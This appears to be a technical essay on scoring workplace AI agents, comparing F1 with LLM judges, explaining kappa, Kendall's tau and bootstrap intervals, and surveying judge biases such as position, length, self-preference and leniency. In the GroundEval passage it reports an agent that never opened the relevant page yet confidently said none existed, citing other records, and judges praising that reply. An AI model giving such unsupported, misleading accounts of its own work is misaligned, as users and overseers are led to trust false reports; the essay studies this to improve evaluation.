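The two judges rank GPT-4o and Claude in opposite orders. GPT-4o leads by 0.04 with GPT-4 as judge, and Claude leads by 0.01 with Gemini as judge. If the scores are pass rates, each has a standard error of about 0.02, so neither lead is large enough to show which agent is better. Both judges rank o1-mini first and the small Llama model last.

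A larger reversal appears among the DSPy agents that reasoned step by step, where GPT-4o leads Claude by 0.08 with GPT-4 as judge and trails it by 0.03 with Gemini. Across all eight combinations of framework and planning approach, the two judges put nine of the 80 pairs of agents in opposite orders, and six more pairs are tied under one judge. None of the nine reversals involves the small Llama model, which scored far below the others.

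The choice of judge also affects the headline result. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that the most capable models complete only 41.8% of tasks. The closest score to this for an agent that made its own plan is 0.41, for o1-mini with DSPy and ReAct when Gemini was the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same agent scored 0.38.

Human experts also graded the o1-mini agent that used LangChain and ReAct, and found that it succeeded on 31% of tasks. The judges gave it higher scores, 0.35 and 0.39. They may have been too generous, but chance alone could explain both gaps. The judges graded all 500 tasks, while the human figure appears to come from a sample of 100, which makes it compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 41%.

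The size of Gemini's gap to the human result is uncertain. Vishwakarma and colleagues' project page lists Gemini's score for this agent as 0.32 instead of 0.39, which would make the gap 1 point instead of 8. The GPT-4o and Claude scores are the same in both places, so their swap does not depend on which version is right.

The experts' notes suggest one way a judge could be too generous. Of the 69 failures the experts found, 14 were answers that met the general goal but left out important details such as employee IDs or dates. The LlamaIndex prompt tells judges to ignore this kind of omission. A judge that followed that instruction and otherwise agreed with the experts could pass as many as 45% of the tasks. Testing this would require the judges' verdicts on the same 100 tasks.

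### The F1 scores in the appendix

The main text of the Fujitsu paper reports only judge scores, but its appendix gives F1 scores for the same agent systems by business area. This makes it one of the few direct comparisons of F1 and a judge on workplace tasks. The paper does not specify whether the scores are token F1 or item F1. The table compares GPT-4o and o1-mini, again with LangChain and ReAct, using GPT-4 as the judge.

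| Business area | GPT-4o, F1 | o1-mini, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | o1-mini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Human resources | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| IT | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Business operations | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Average of the five areas | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.292 | 0.348 |

GPT-4o has a slightly higher average F1 than o1-mini, but o1-mini has the higher average judge score. However, the two metrics never rank the systems in opposite order within a single area. GPT-4o scores higher on both metrics in software engineering, human resources and IT, and o1-mini scores higher on both in business operations. In sales, the systems tie on F1 and o1-mini has the higher judge score.

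The average scores rank the two agents differently largely because of business operations, where o1-mini leads by 0.11 on F1 and by 0.38 with the judge. Without that area, GPT-4o leads on both scores. The two scores differ mostly in the size of o1-mini's lead in business operations, but a buyer who looked only at the averages might think they differ more generally on which agent is better.

GPT-4o's F1 may also have benefited from how the reference answers were made. Vishwakarma and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the tasks and reference answers, and experts later checked the answers. An agent built on GPT-4o may use similar words, which would raise its F1 without making its answers more accurate. Across all eight combinations of framework and planning approach, with the five areas weighted equally, F1 and the GPT-4 judge rank six pairs of models that include GPT-4o in opposite orders.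 GPT-4o ranks higher on F1 in five of them. This fits the explanation, but the pairs are not independent, and three of the five come from a single combination.

In total, F1 and the GPT-4 judge put nine of the 80 pairs in opposite orders, the same number as the two judges did. The counts are only roughly comparable, because one uses averages of the five areas and the other uses scores for all 500 tasks. Still, on this benchmark, replacing F1 with a judge seems to have changed the order of agents about as often as replacing one judge with another. The published tables contain only totals, so they do not show how often F1 and the judge agreed on individual answers.

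## Measuring how far the two scores agree

To measure how often F1 and a judge agree on individual answers, evaluators need both scores for every answer from the same run of the agent. If the scores come from different runs, changes in the agent's behaviour will look like disagreement between the scorers. Evaluators can then compare the verdicts, followed by the graded scores and the rankings of the agent systems.

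### Agreement on verdicts

In an invented example, agents answer 200 workplace questions. The evaluators count an F1 of 0.50 or more as a pass, and the judge gives each answer a yes/no verdict.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 passes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| F1 fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The scorers agree on 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%. Some of this agreement would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated. The judge passes 70% of answers and F1 passes 50%, so by chance they would both pass 35% and both fail 15%, which makes 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

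kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa does not show which scorer is more lenient. Here the judge alone passes 50 answers and F1 alone passes only 10. Because the judge passes 70% of answers and F1 passes 50%, they could agree on at most 80%, and kappa could not exceed 0.60. The difference in pass rates accounts for two-thirds of the gap between kappa and 1.

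A different F1 pass mark changes the table, even though the answers and the judge's verdicts stay the same:

| F1 pass mark | Both pass | Only judge passes | Only F1 passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 135 | 5 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 82 | 2 | 58 | 58% | 0.28 |

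Lowering the F1 pass mark from 0.50 to 0.20 raises agreement but reduces kappa, because F1 then passes 90% of answers and would often match the judge by chance. Evaluators should set both this pass mark and the judge's in advance, for example on a separate set of answers, because choosing the mark that gives the highest kappa afterwards overstates the agreement.

Kappa also depends on what share of the agents' answers are correct. Suppose F1 and the judge each give the right verdict 90% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 82% of the time however good the agents are. If the agents get half the answers right, kappa is 0.64. If they get 95% right, kappa falls to 0.25, even though both scorers are still 90% accurate.

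This happens in real agent tests too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compared judges with human labels on runs of coding agents, several judges had kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement, mostly because some kinds of violation were rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no further information. In the example above, when the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 95%, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25, PABAK stays at 0.64 and AC1 rises to 0.76. Since the choice of statistic can make the same two scorers look worse, unchanged or better, evaluators should publish the four counts alongside whichever statistic they prefer.

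Raw agreement and kappa should also cover the same answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, probably accounts for only part of this gap, because with two equally common verdicts, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining gap may arise because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

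### When a correlation is suitable

When both scores are graded, applying a pass mark discards information, while a correlation uses the full scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Either would suit a comparison between item F1 on long lists and a judge's score for completeness. Neither can detect that one score is consistently higher than the other. If the judge's score is always 0.30 above F1, both correlations are still 1.

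Correlations are less useful when most scores are at the extremes. Many workplace answers are either right or wrong, so F1 scores cluster at 0 and 1. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a large test of how well LLM judges rank systems, found that judges also gave certain scores much more often than others.

If both scores are only ever 0 or 1, Pearson's correlation is another summary of the same four counts. For the 200 invented answers, it is 0.44. The correlation becomes unstable when nearly every answer passes. Suppose both scorers pass 196 of 200 answers, and each fails two that the other passes. They agree on 98% of answers, but the correlation is −0.01. If they instead both pass 197, both fail one, and each fail one that the other passes, agreement rises by only one percentage point, but the correlation rises to 0.49.

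Weighted kappa can measure agreement between a judge and a human expert who both use a 1-to-5 scale. It treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa has the same weakness. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns legal texts, reports weighted kappas of up to 0.74 on the two rating scales where scores varied appreciably, but notes that when one rating dominates, small fluctuations can push kappa below zero.

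Evaluators also have to decide which scores to correlate. If they pool every answer from every agent, easy tasks tend to score high on both measures and hard tasks low. The correlation can then be high even if F1 and the judge rarely rank the same agent higher on a given task. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) avoid this in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* by calculating a correlation across systems for each input and then averaging the correlations. For a system-level correlation, they average each system's scores first and then correlate the averages.

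### From verdicts to rankings

F1 and the judge can rank two systems in the same order or in opposite orders with the same kappa. Suppose the 200 answers come from two agent systems, X and Y, with 100 answers each. F1 passes 55 of X's answers and 45 of Y's. The judge fails five of those answers from each system and passes 50 answers that F1 fails. Kappa is 0.40 however those 50 answers are divided between the systems. If they are split evenly, the judge passes 75 of X's answers and 65 of Y's, so X still leads. If ten are X's and 40 are Y's, the judge passes 60 of X's answers and 80 of Y's, so Y leads.

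Gera and colleagues also argue that judges' errors distort a ranking when they favour particular systems. They had 48 judges score 63 systems' responses to 500 general chatbot instructions, then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on human votes. The judges that were best at judging individual answers were not always the best at ranking systems. Most judges strongly favoured one system, Athene-70B, and many placed it first. GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. The way a judge gave its score, such as a number or a verbal grade, mattered nearly as much as which model was used as the judge.

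The usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau. Evaluators take every possible pair of systems and count how many the two scores put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. Without ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. The tau-b variant adjusts the denominator for ties. The best judge in *JuStRank* reached a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it put roughly one pair in twelve in the wrong order.

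### Six memory systems and three judge prompts

In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on LoCoMo and scored the answers with both F1 and GPT-4o mini as a judge. The judge used three prompts, taken from the papers that introduced MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem. This evidence concerns F1 itself, but the task is conversational memory rather than enterprise work.

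| Memory system | F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| AMem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

Of the 15 pairs among the six systems, F1 and the judge with the MAGMA prompt rank two in opposite orders. F1 ranks Nemori above MAGMA (0.502 to 0.467) and SimpleMem above AMem (0.268 to 0.116), while the judge ranks MAGMA above Nemori (0.670 to 0.602) and AMem above SimpleMem (0.480 to 0.294). The other 13 pairs are in the same order, so tau is (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.73. With the Nemori prompt, only the order of SimpleMem and AMem differs from F1's, and tau is 0.87. The SimpleMem prompt gives the same ranking as the MAGMA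 prompt.

Jiang and colleagues describe the difference between F1 and the judge as a "significant disconnect", and consider the judge's rankings highly consistent across prompts. The rankings do not support that contrast. The MAGMA and Nemori prompts disagree on one pair, so their tau is 0.87, exactly the same as the tau between F1 and the Nemori prompt. That one pair also decides which system comes first. MAGMA wins with the prompt from its own paper, and Nemori wins with the prompt from its own paper. (Jiang is also the lead author of the MAGMA paper.)

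With the MAGMA prompt, the judge's score is 0.026 above F1 for SimpleMem but 0.364 above it for AMem. Jiang and colleagues attribute AMem's larger gap to its giving correct answers in its own words, which F1 penalizes. That is plausible given how strongly answer style affects F1, but they do not report F1 for shortened answers. Wu and colleagues did test this on LoCoMo, and the tau between F1 and the judge rose from 0.60 to 0.87 after they shortened the answers.

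The judge prompts may also contribute to the gap. The SimpleMem prompt tells the judge to accept dates that are a day or two off. An answer of "8 May" would pass when the correct date is 7 May, but a one-day error in a contract deadline would be a serious mistake.

### Why six systems say little about tau

A tau of 0.73 is good evidence that the two rankings are related. Only 20 of the 720 possible orderings of six systems differ from a given ordering by two pairs or fewer, so a random ranking would agree this well about 3% of the time. Tau is a much less reliable guide to how strong the relationship is, because each reversed pair changes it by 0.13. If Jiang and colleagues had left out AMem, F1 and the Nemori prompt would have ranked the other five systems identically. If they had instead left out MemoryOS and MemSkill, on which F1 and the judge agree, the tau with the MAGMA prompt would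 have been 0.33.

Han and Kim's chatbot study ranked nine systems, which is still few. A fall in tau from 0.89 to 0.67 meant that four more of the 36 pairs were in a different order from the human ranking. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real judges did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range, so the rankings alone could not distinguish a biased judge from one that disagreed at random.

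Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in kappa or tau with a *bootstrap*. To do this for tau, they

1. draw tasks at random from the test, with replacement, until they have as many as the original test (some tasks will appear twice and others not at all);
2. keep all systems' F1 and judge scores for each drawn task, and recalculate the averages, the rankings and tau;
3. repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

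Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. For F1, evaluators need the standard deviation of the actual scores, because the pass/fail formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), tends to make the error bars too wide.

Tasks that share a customer, a document or a conversation are not independent, so evaluators should draw them in whole groups. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also draws each question together with all its paraphrases.

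Drawing tasks at random shows how tau might vary for the same agent systems on similar tasks, which is what a company choosing among those systems needs to know. To support a general claim that F1 and judges agree, evaluators would also have to draw systems at random, because the claim must hold for other systems. In 2021 simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, 95% intervals based on drawing only inputs contained the system-level correlation for new systems and inputs just 58% to 70% of the time. Drawing both systems and inputs raised this to between 82% and 98%.

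These intervals can be very wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the tau between human scores and ROUGE-2, an F1 over two-word sequences, with 16 systems and 100 documents. Averaging the automatic scores over all 11,490 test documents, while still using human scores for only 100, narrowed the intervals by an average of 51% across the metrics on that dataset and 16% on another. Evaluators who can run the judge on only some tasks can similarly calculate F1 on all of them. The study used news summaries and human graders, so its figures are only a rough guide to agreement between F1 and an LLM judge on workplace tasks.

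A bootstrap cannot show that the judge is wrong. If a judge always favours one vendor's style, every resample will contain the same bias. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) criticizes the common practice of reporting only sampling noise, which treats the judge as perfectly accurate.

### Running the agents more than once

An agent may also succeed on a task in one run and fail it in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and scored them with software tests. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most likely output every time, did not remove the variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports large differences between three runs on workplace software, including an expense-reimbursement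 task.

Scores from a deterministic check can vary more between runs than a judge's scores. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of one coding agent five times and traced 60.5% of the variation in its overall score to formal verification, which checks whether the agent reached the required final state. Half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others because the agent's work changed between runs, while the rules of the check stayed the same.

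Evaluators can reduce this noise by running each task several times, scoring every run with both F1 and the judge, and averaging within each task before the bootstrap. In an example by Miller, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but repeats alone could not cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so after a few runs per task, it is better to add tasks.

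### Near ties and clear reversals

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) measured how much clearly separated systems inflate the tau between popular chatbot leaderboards and human rankings. One version of AlpacaEval, which uses a judge, had a tau of 0.87 overall but 0.20 for pairs of models less than two points apart.

When F1 and a judge rank two systems in opposite orders, evaluators should therefore check whether each score shows a real difference between them, ideally by comparing the systems task by task. Suppose the judge passes 140 of system X's 200 answers and 128 of system Y's, a lead of 6 percentage points. If the evaluators treat the two results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the systems could be equally good. But if the judge gives both systems the same verdict on 170 tasks, passes only X on 21 and passes only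 Y on 9, the paired interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation from tasks that are easy or hard for both systems.

The evaluators then do the same with the F1 scores. If Y scores higher on F1 and both intervals exclude zero, the systems clearly rank in opposite orders on the two scores, and adding similar tasks would probably not change that. If either interval includes zero, the evaluators cannot yet tell which system is better on at least one of the scores.

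Comparing every pair of six systems takes 15 comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance, so evaluators who do this need wider intervals. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes this correction, along with paired, grouped and bootstrap intervals.

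Jiang and colleagues give no error bars or scores for individual questions, but one of the two reversals in their table is much larger than the other. Nemori and MAGMA are 0.035 apart on F1 and 0.016 to 0.068 apart with the judge, and which one the judge scores higher depends on the prompt. A buyer could reasonably treat them as tied. SimpleMem leads AMem by 0.152 on F1 but trails it by 0.186 to 0.214 with the judge. Even with only 300 independent questions, the standard error of the gap in judge scores would be about 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same model, GPT-4o mini, applied all three prompts, and a bias in that model could have produced a similar gap each time.

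## Testing the judge for known biases

A judge is biased if something unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its length or the model that wrote it, changes the score. A bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so rerunning the judge or adding tasks does not remove it. Evaluators can test for bias by changing a single feature that should not matter and checking whether the scores change.

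The main biases of LLM judges have been known since 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. They found that GPT-4 agreed strongly with human preferences about chatbot answers. They also reported, as Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentJudgeBench*, that judges favoured answers in certain positions, long answers and their own answers. Most measurements on newer judges also come from outside the workplace, and none compares a judge with F1. *AgentJudgeBench* comes closest, because it compares judges with a rule-based scorer on workplace tool calls.

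### The order of the answers

When comparing two answers side by side, many judges favour the one in a particular position. Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

Suppose a judge compares two equally good agent systems on 200 tasks and picks the first answer 62.5% of the time. If system X's answer always comes first, X wins about 125 to 75, which looks like a clear lead.

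Position bias grows when the choice is difficult. When the order of the answers was swapped, the median judge in Norman and colleagues' tests changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs, but on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adds that position matters most when the two answers are close in quality, as the answers of two leading vendors often are.

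The position a judge favours can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. On a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose the second answer in both orders for 273 pairs and the first answer in both orders for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041. A judge's published bias score is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will behave on a company's own tasks.

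Checking that a judge repeats its verdicts will not reveal position bias. Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable but also had the largest position bias. Judging about a hundred pairs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes will test for it. Judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict corrects for the bias, but it doubles the number of judgments and can leave many ties between systems that perform similarly.

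Grading each answer separately prevents bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the score descriptions in the rubric may still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based judging. Evaluators can check for it by listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 and seeing whether the scores change.

### Length

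Longer answers often contain more information, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which GPT-4 preferred the longer of two similarly good answers, and sometimes a long answer that was wrong. This bias especially complicates a comparison with token F1, because a judge that favors length would raise a wordy agent's score while F1 lowered it.

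Recent measurements of length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and suggest that the bias has shrunk over two generations of models. But *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which is not the trivia study of the same name, found a strong preference for padded answers in three of its four judges. On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama judge scored 0.44 and the judges labelled Pro and Flash scored 0.40 and 0.24. A Claude judge scored −0.12, a slight preference for the unpadded answer. All four usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they could recognise missing content.

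The padding test is probably the better evidence because it changes length while holding quality roughly constant. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer is often more complete, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. A correlation so close to zero may therefore be due more to the measure than to the judges. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt.

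A scorer can also favour short answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. The same calculation on the maths results in *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives +34 points for one model, which favoured longer answers, and −25 for another, which favoured shorter ones. That study tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, so the figures show only that the direction of the bias can vary.

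*One Bias After Another* also supplies a reusable prompt for having a model rewrite an answer at least two or three times longer while keeping the answer the same. Evaluators can apply it to 50 right and 50 wrong answers, confirm that the rewriting changed no facts, and compare the judge's pass rates before and after padding. If more of the wrong answers pass after padding, the judge is rewarding length at the expense of accuracy.

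Grading each factual requirement separately reduces the effect of answer length on the verdict. Evaluators should also exclude concision, which the LlamaIndex rubric rewards, from a correctness score. They could instead shorten every answer before judging, but this has the same risks as shortening answers for F1.

### The judge's own model and its relatives

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that judges favour their own answers, and linked this to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes another explanation from earlier work, that a judge may prefer any text it finds predictable, and it finds its own text very predictable. The question is still open. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that the bias was linked to self-recognition and, more weakly, to predictability.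 Hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. To separate quality from bias, Pombal and colleagues used coding tasks where software tests had already shown what each answer got wrong. They measured how often a judge marked a failed test as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

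GPT-5's ratio was 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6, and the other ten judges' ratios ran from 0.8 to 2.2. GPT-5's bias had less practical effect than its ratio suggests, because the judge was 97% accurate and rarely passed other models' failures. Still, the bias is hard to attribute to difficulty alone. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

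Their results for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with written requirements, show the effect on a final score more clearly. Compared with how it scored models in general, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. A bonus like GPT-5's is larger than the gap between the first and eighth agent systems in Banerjee and colleagues' test, so it could easily change which system ranks first.

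Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker on HealthBench. Gemma 3 27B overrated the smaller Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points, which Pombal and colleagues count as a family effect, but two judges from the Qwen family overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9 points. On the coding tasks, Pombal and colleagues report family preferences similar to the judges' preferences for their own outputs.

Evidence of self-preference is mixed for workplace tool calls. Verma and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 judged its own plans, its average error was in line with its errors on other models' plans, except on the order of the calls. There it scored its own plans 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for any other model's. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a control judge and found nothing unusual in its average scores for GPT-5.4's plans. But GPT-OSS-120B is also an OpenAI model,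 so this check cannot rule out a preference for models from the same family.

Evaluators can test for self-preference by having judges from several model families grade the same answers. In an invented example, system X uses a model from family P and system Y uses one from family Q.

| Judge | Score for X | Score for Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from family P | 74 | 70 | +4 |
| Model from family Q | 69 | 71 | −2 |
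| Model from family R | 70 | 69 | +1 |

X's lead is 3 points larger with the judge from family P than with the judge from family R, and 3 points smaller with the judge from family Q. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* makes a similar comparison using ranks. Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Counting only wins would have missed this difference, because Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

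The simplest fix for self-preference is to grade every agent with one judge from a model family that none of the agents uses. If all the agents run on the same model, self-preference should affect them about equally and matter less. Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference in side-by-side comparisons than in separate grading, which is another reason to grade answers one at a time.

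### Confident prose and missing evidence

An answer with precise names and dates can look well researched even if the agent never found the relevant record. Evidence that such answers mislead LLM judges is limited. The clearest example is one case in *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a system that scores agents by comparing their answers and recorded searches with fixed requirements.

An agent in a simulated company had to find out whether anyone had created a certain Confluence page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and replied that there was no such page, citing a plausible meeting record and a page by somebody else. Flynt gave the question and the reply to two judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.90 and praised the agent for checking all the Confluence activity that day, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval gave 0 for the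 answer and 0.273 for the search, for a combined score of 0.191.

Neither judge had the search log or the correct answer, so neither could detect what the agent had missed. The case is better evidence that judges need the right information than that they favor confident prose. Comparing the agent's answer with the correct one was enough to fail it, and that is how GroundEval arrived at its 0, although Flynt argues that scoring only the final answer also misses failures of this kind. The search log matters more when an agent reaches the right answer by luck or from records it should not have used.

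To test whether confident wording alone makes the judge more likely to pass an answer, evaluators can write a hesitant and a confident version of each of 50 wrong answers, keeping the claims the same, and compare the pass rates. If the confident versions pass more often, evaluators should give the judge the agent's tool log and require it to name the record that supports each claim.

### Leniency

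A judge usually passes an answer unless it finds something wrong, so every error it overlooks raises the score. Suppose a judge passes all right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An agent that gets 80% of tasks right scores 86%, and one that gets 60% right scores 72%. The agents are still ranked correctly, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, and both look more reliable than they are. If the judge is more lenient towards one agent's style, the ranking can also change.

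*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested how much strictness varies between judges on finance work. The Microsoft benchmark has 251 questions about customer and supplier accounts, public companies' results and business briefs. GPT-5.2 normally grades the answers against a list of requirements. For this test, Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers of one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

GPT-5.2 was usually the stricter judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were 0.10 to 0.13 lower on clarity but only 0.037 lower on accuracy. The two judges ranked the answers in nearly the same order on accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.944. The accuracy requirements concern figures in the company's own records, which leave little to interpretation. The correlation was −0.06 on citations in the public-company questions, where almost every answer scored close to the maximum, so tiny differences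 determined the order.

Pauli and colleagues conclude that the ranking of agents does not depend on the judge, but their test cannot show this because both judges graded only one agent. The test also cannot show whether Opus grades leniently in general or only when grading another Claude model. In the main results, which used a GPT judge, the agent built on GPT 5.5 scored 0.67 overall and the one built on Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.63. That gap is about the size of the extra score GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench. A shift of 0.037 is much too small to explain the difference in accuracy between Microsoft's finance agent (0.77) and the Haiku agent (about 0.41).

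In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, Liu (2026) had four judges grade three methods, though on conversational memory rather than enterprise tasks. All four judges ranked the same method first, but its average score ranged from 1.84 to 2.23 out of 5 depending on the judge.

Evaluators can measure a judge's leniency by taking 50 correct answers, putting one serious mistake in each, such as a wrong amount or a missing ticket, and counting how many the judge still passes. Making the judge quote the part of the answer that meets each requirement, and fail the requirement if it finds none, should reduce the number it wrongly passes. Evaluators can also use human labels to correct the scores afterwards.

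### AgentJudgeBench

Verma and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow built the largest of these tests on workplace material. It has 3,808 synthetic records from 15 business areas, such as IT support and contract management. Each record has a request, 8 to 19 available tools, and a correct sequence of two to five tool calls. Every request has easy, medium and hard versions, and the hard version is the least explicit. Five models, from the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 to GPT-5.4, wrote plans for the requests, but the plans were not executed.

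A program scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of tools, argument names, order of calls, and how much of the request it covered. The tool score is similar to item F1 but harsher. If the correct plan has three tools and an agent picks two of them plus a wrong one, item F1 is 0.67, but the tool score is 1 − 2 ÷ 3 = 0.33 because it subtracts both the missing tool and the extra one.

Six general judges and Prometheus 2 then scored the same plans, once with the correct calls in front of them and once without. The general judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point. For each point,

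match = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

*Alignment* is the average match over the four points and all the plans, as a percentage. In one example, a customer asks whether a card payment looks unusual. The plan has to check the payment's time and amount, then combine the two results. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right calls but checked the amount first. The program gave 0.33 for order, because only the last call was in the expected place, and 1 for everything else. QwQ-32B, one of the judges, gave 1 for everything. The matches are 1, 1, 0.33 and 1, so alignment for this plan is 83%. Most people would probably agree with the judge, since the order of the two checks makes no difference.

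Across all models and difficulties, the general judges reached alignments of 69% to 97%, and Prometheus 2 reached 57% to 69%. When the judges could see the correct calls, Prometheus 2 gave the same score as another judge only 42% to 49% of the time, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.07, close to chance. It did worst on argument names and coverage. Its developers trained it to grade text, and Verma and colleagues had to give it a different prompt, so the model alone does not explain the gap.

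These percentages look high partly because most plans were good. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score from the program. Verma and colleagues report those averages separately, and the comparison for the hard requests is unflattering:

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for everything | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
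|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |

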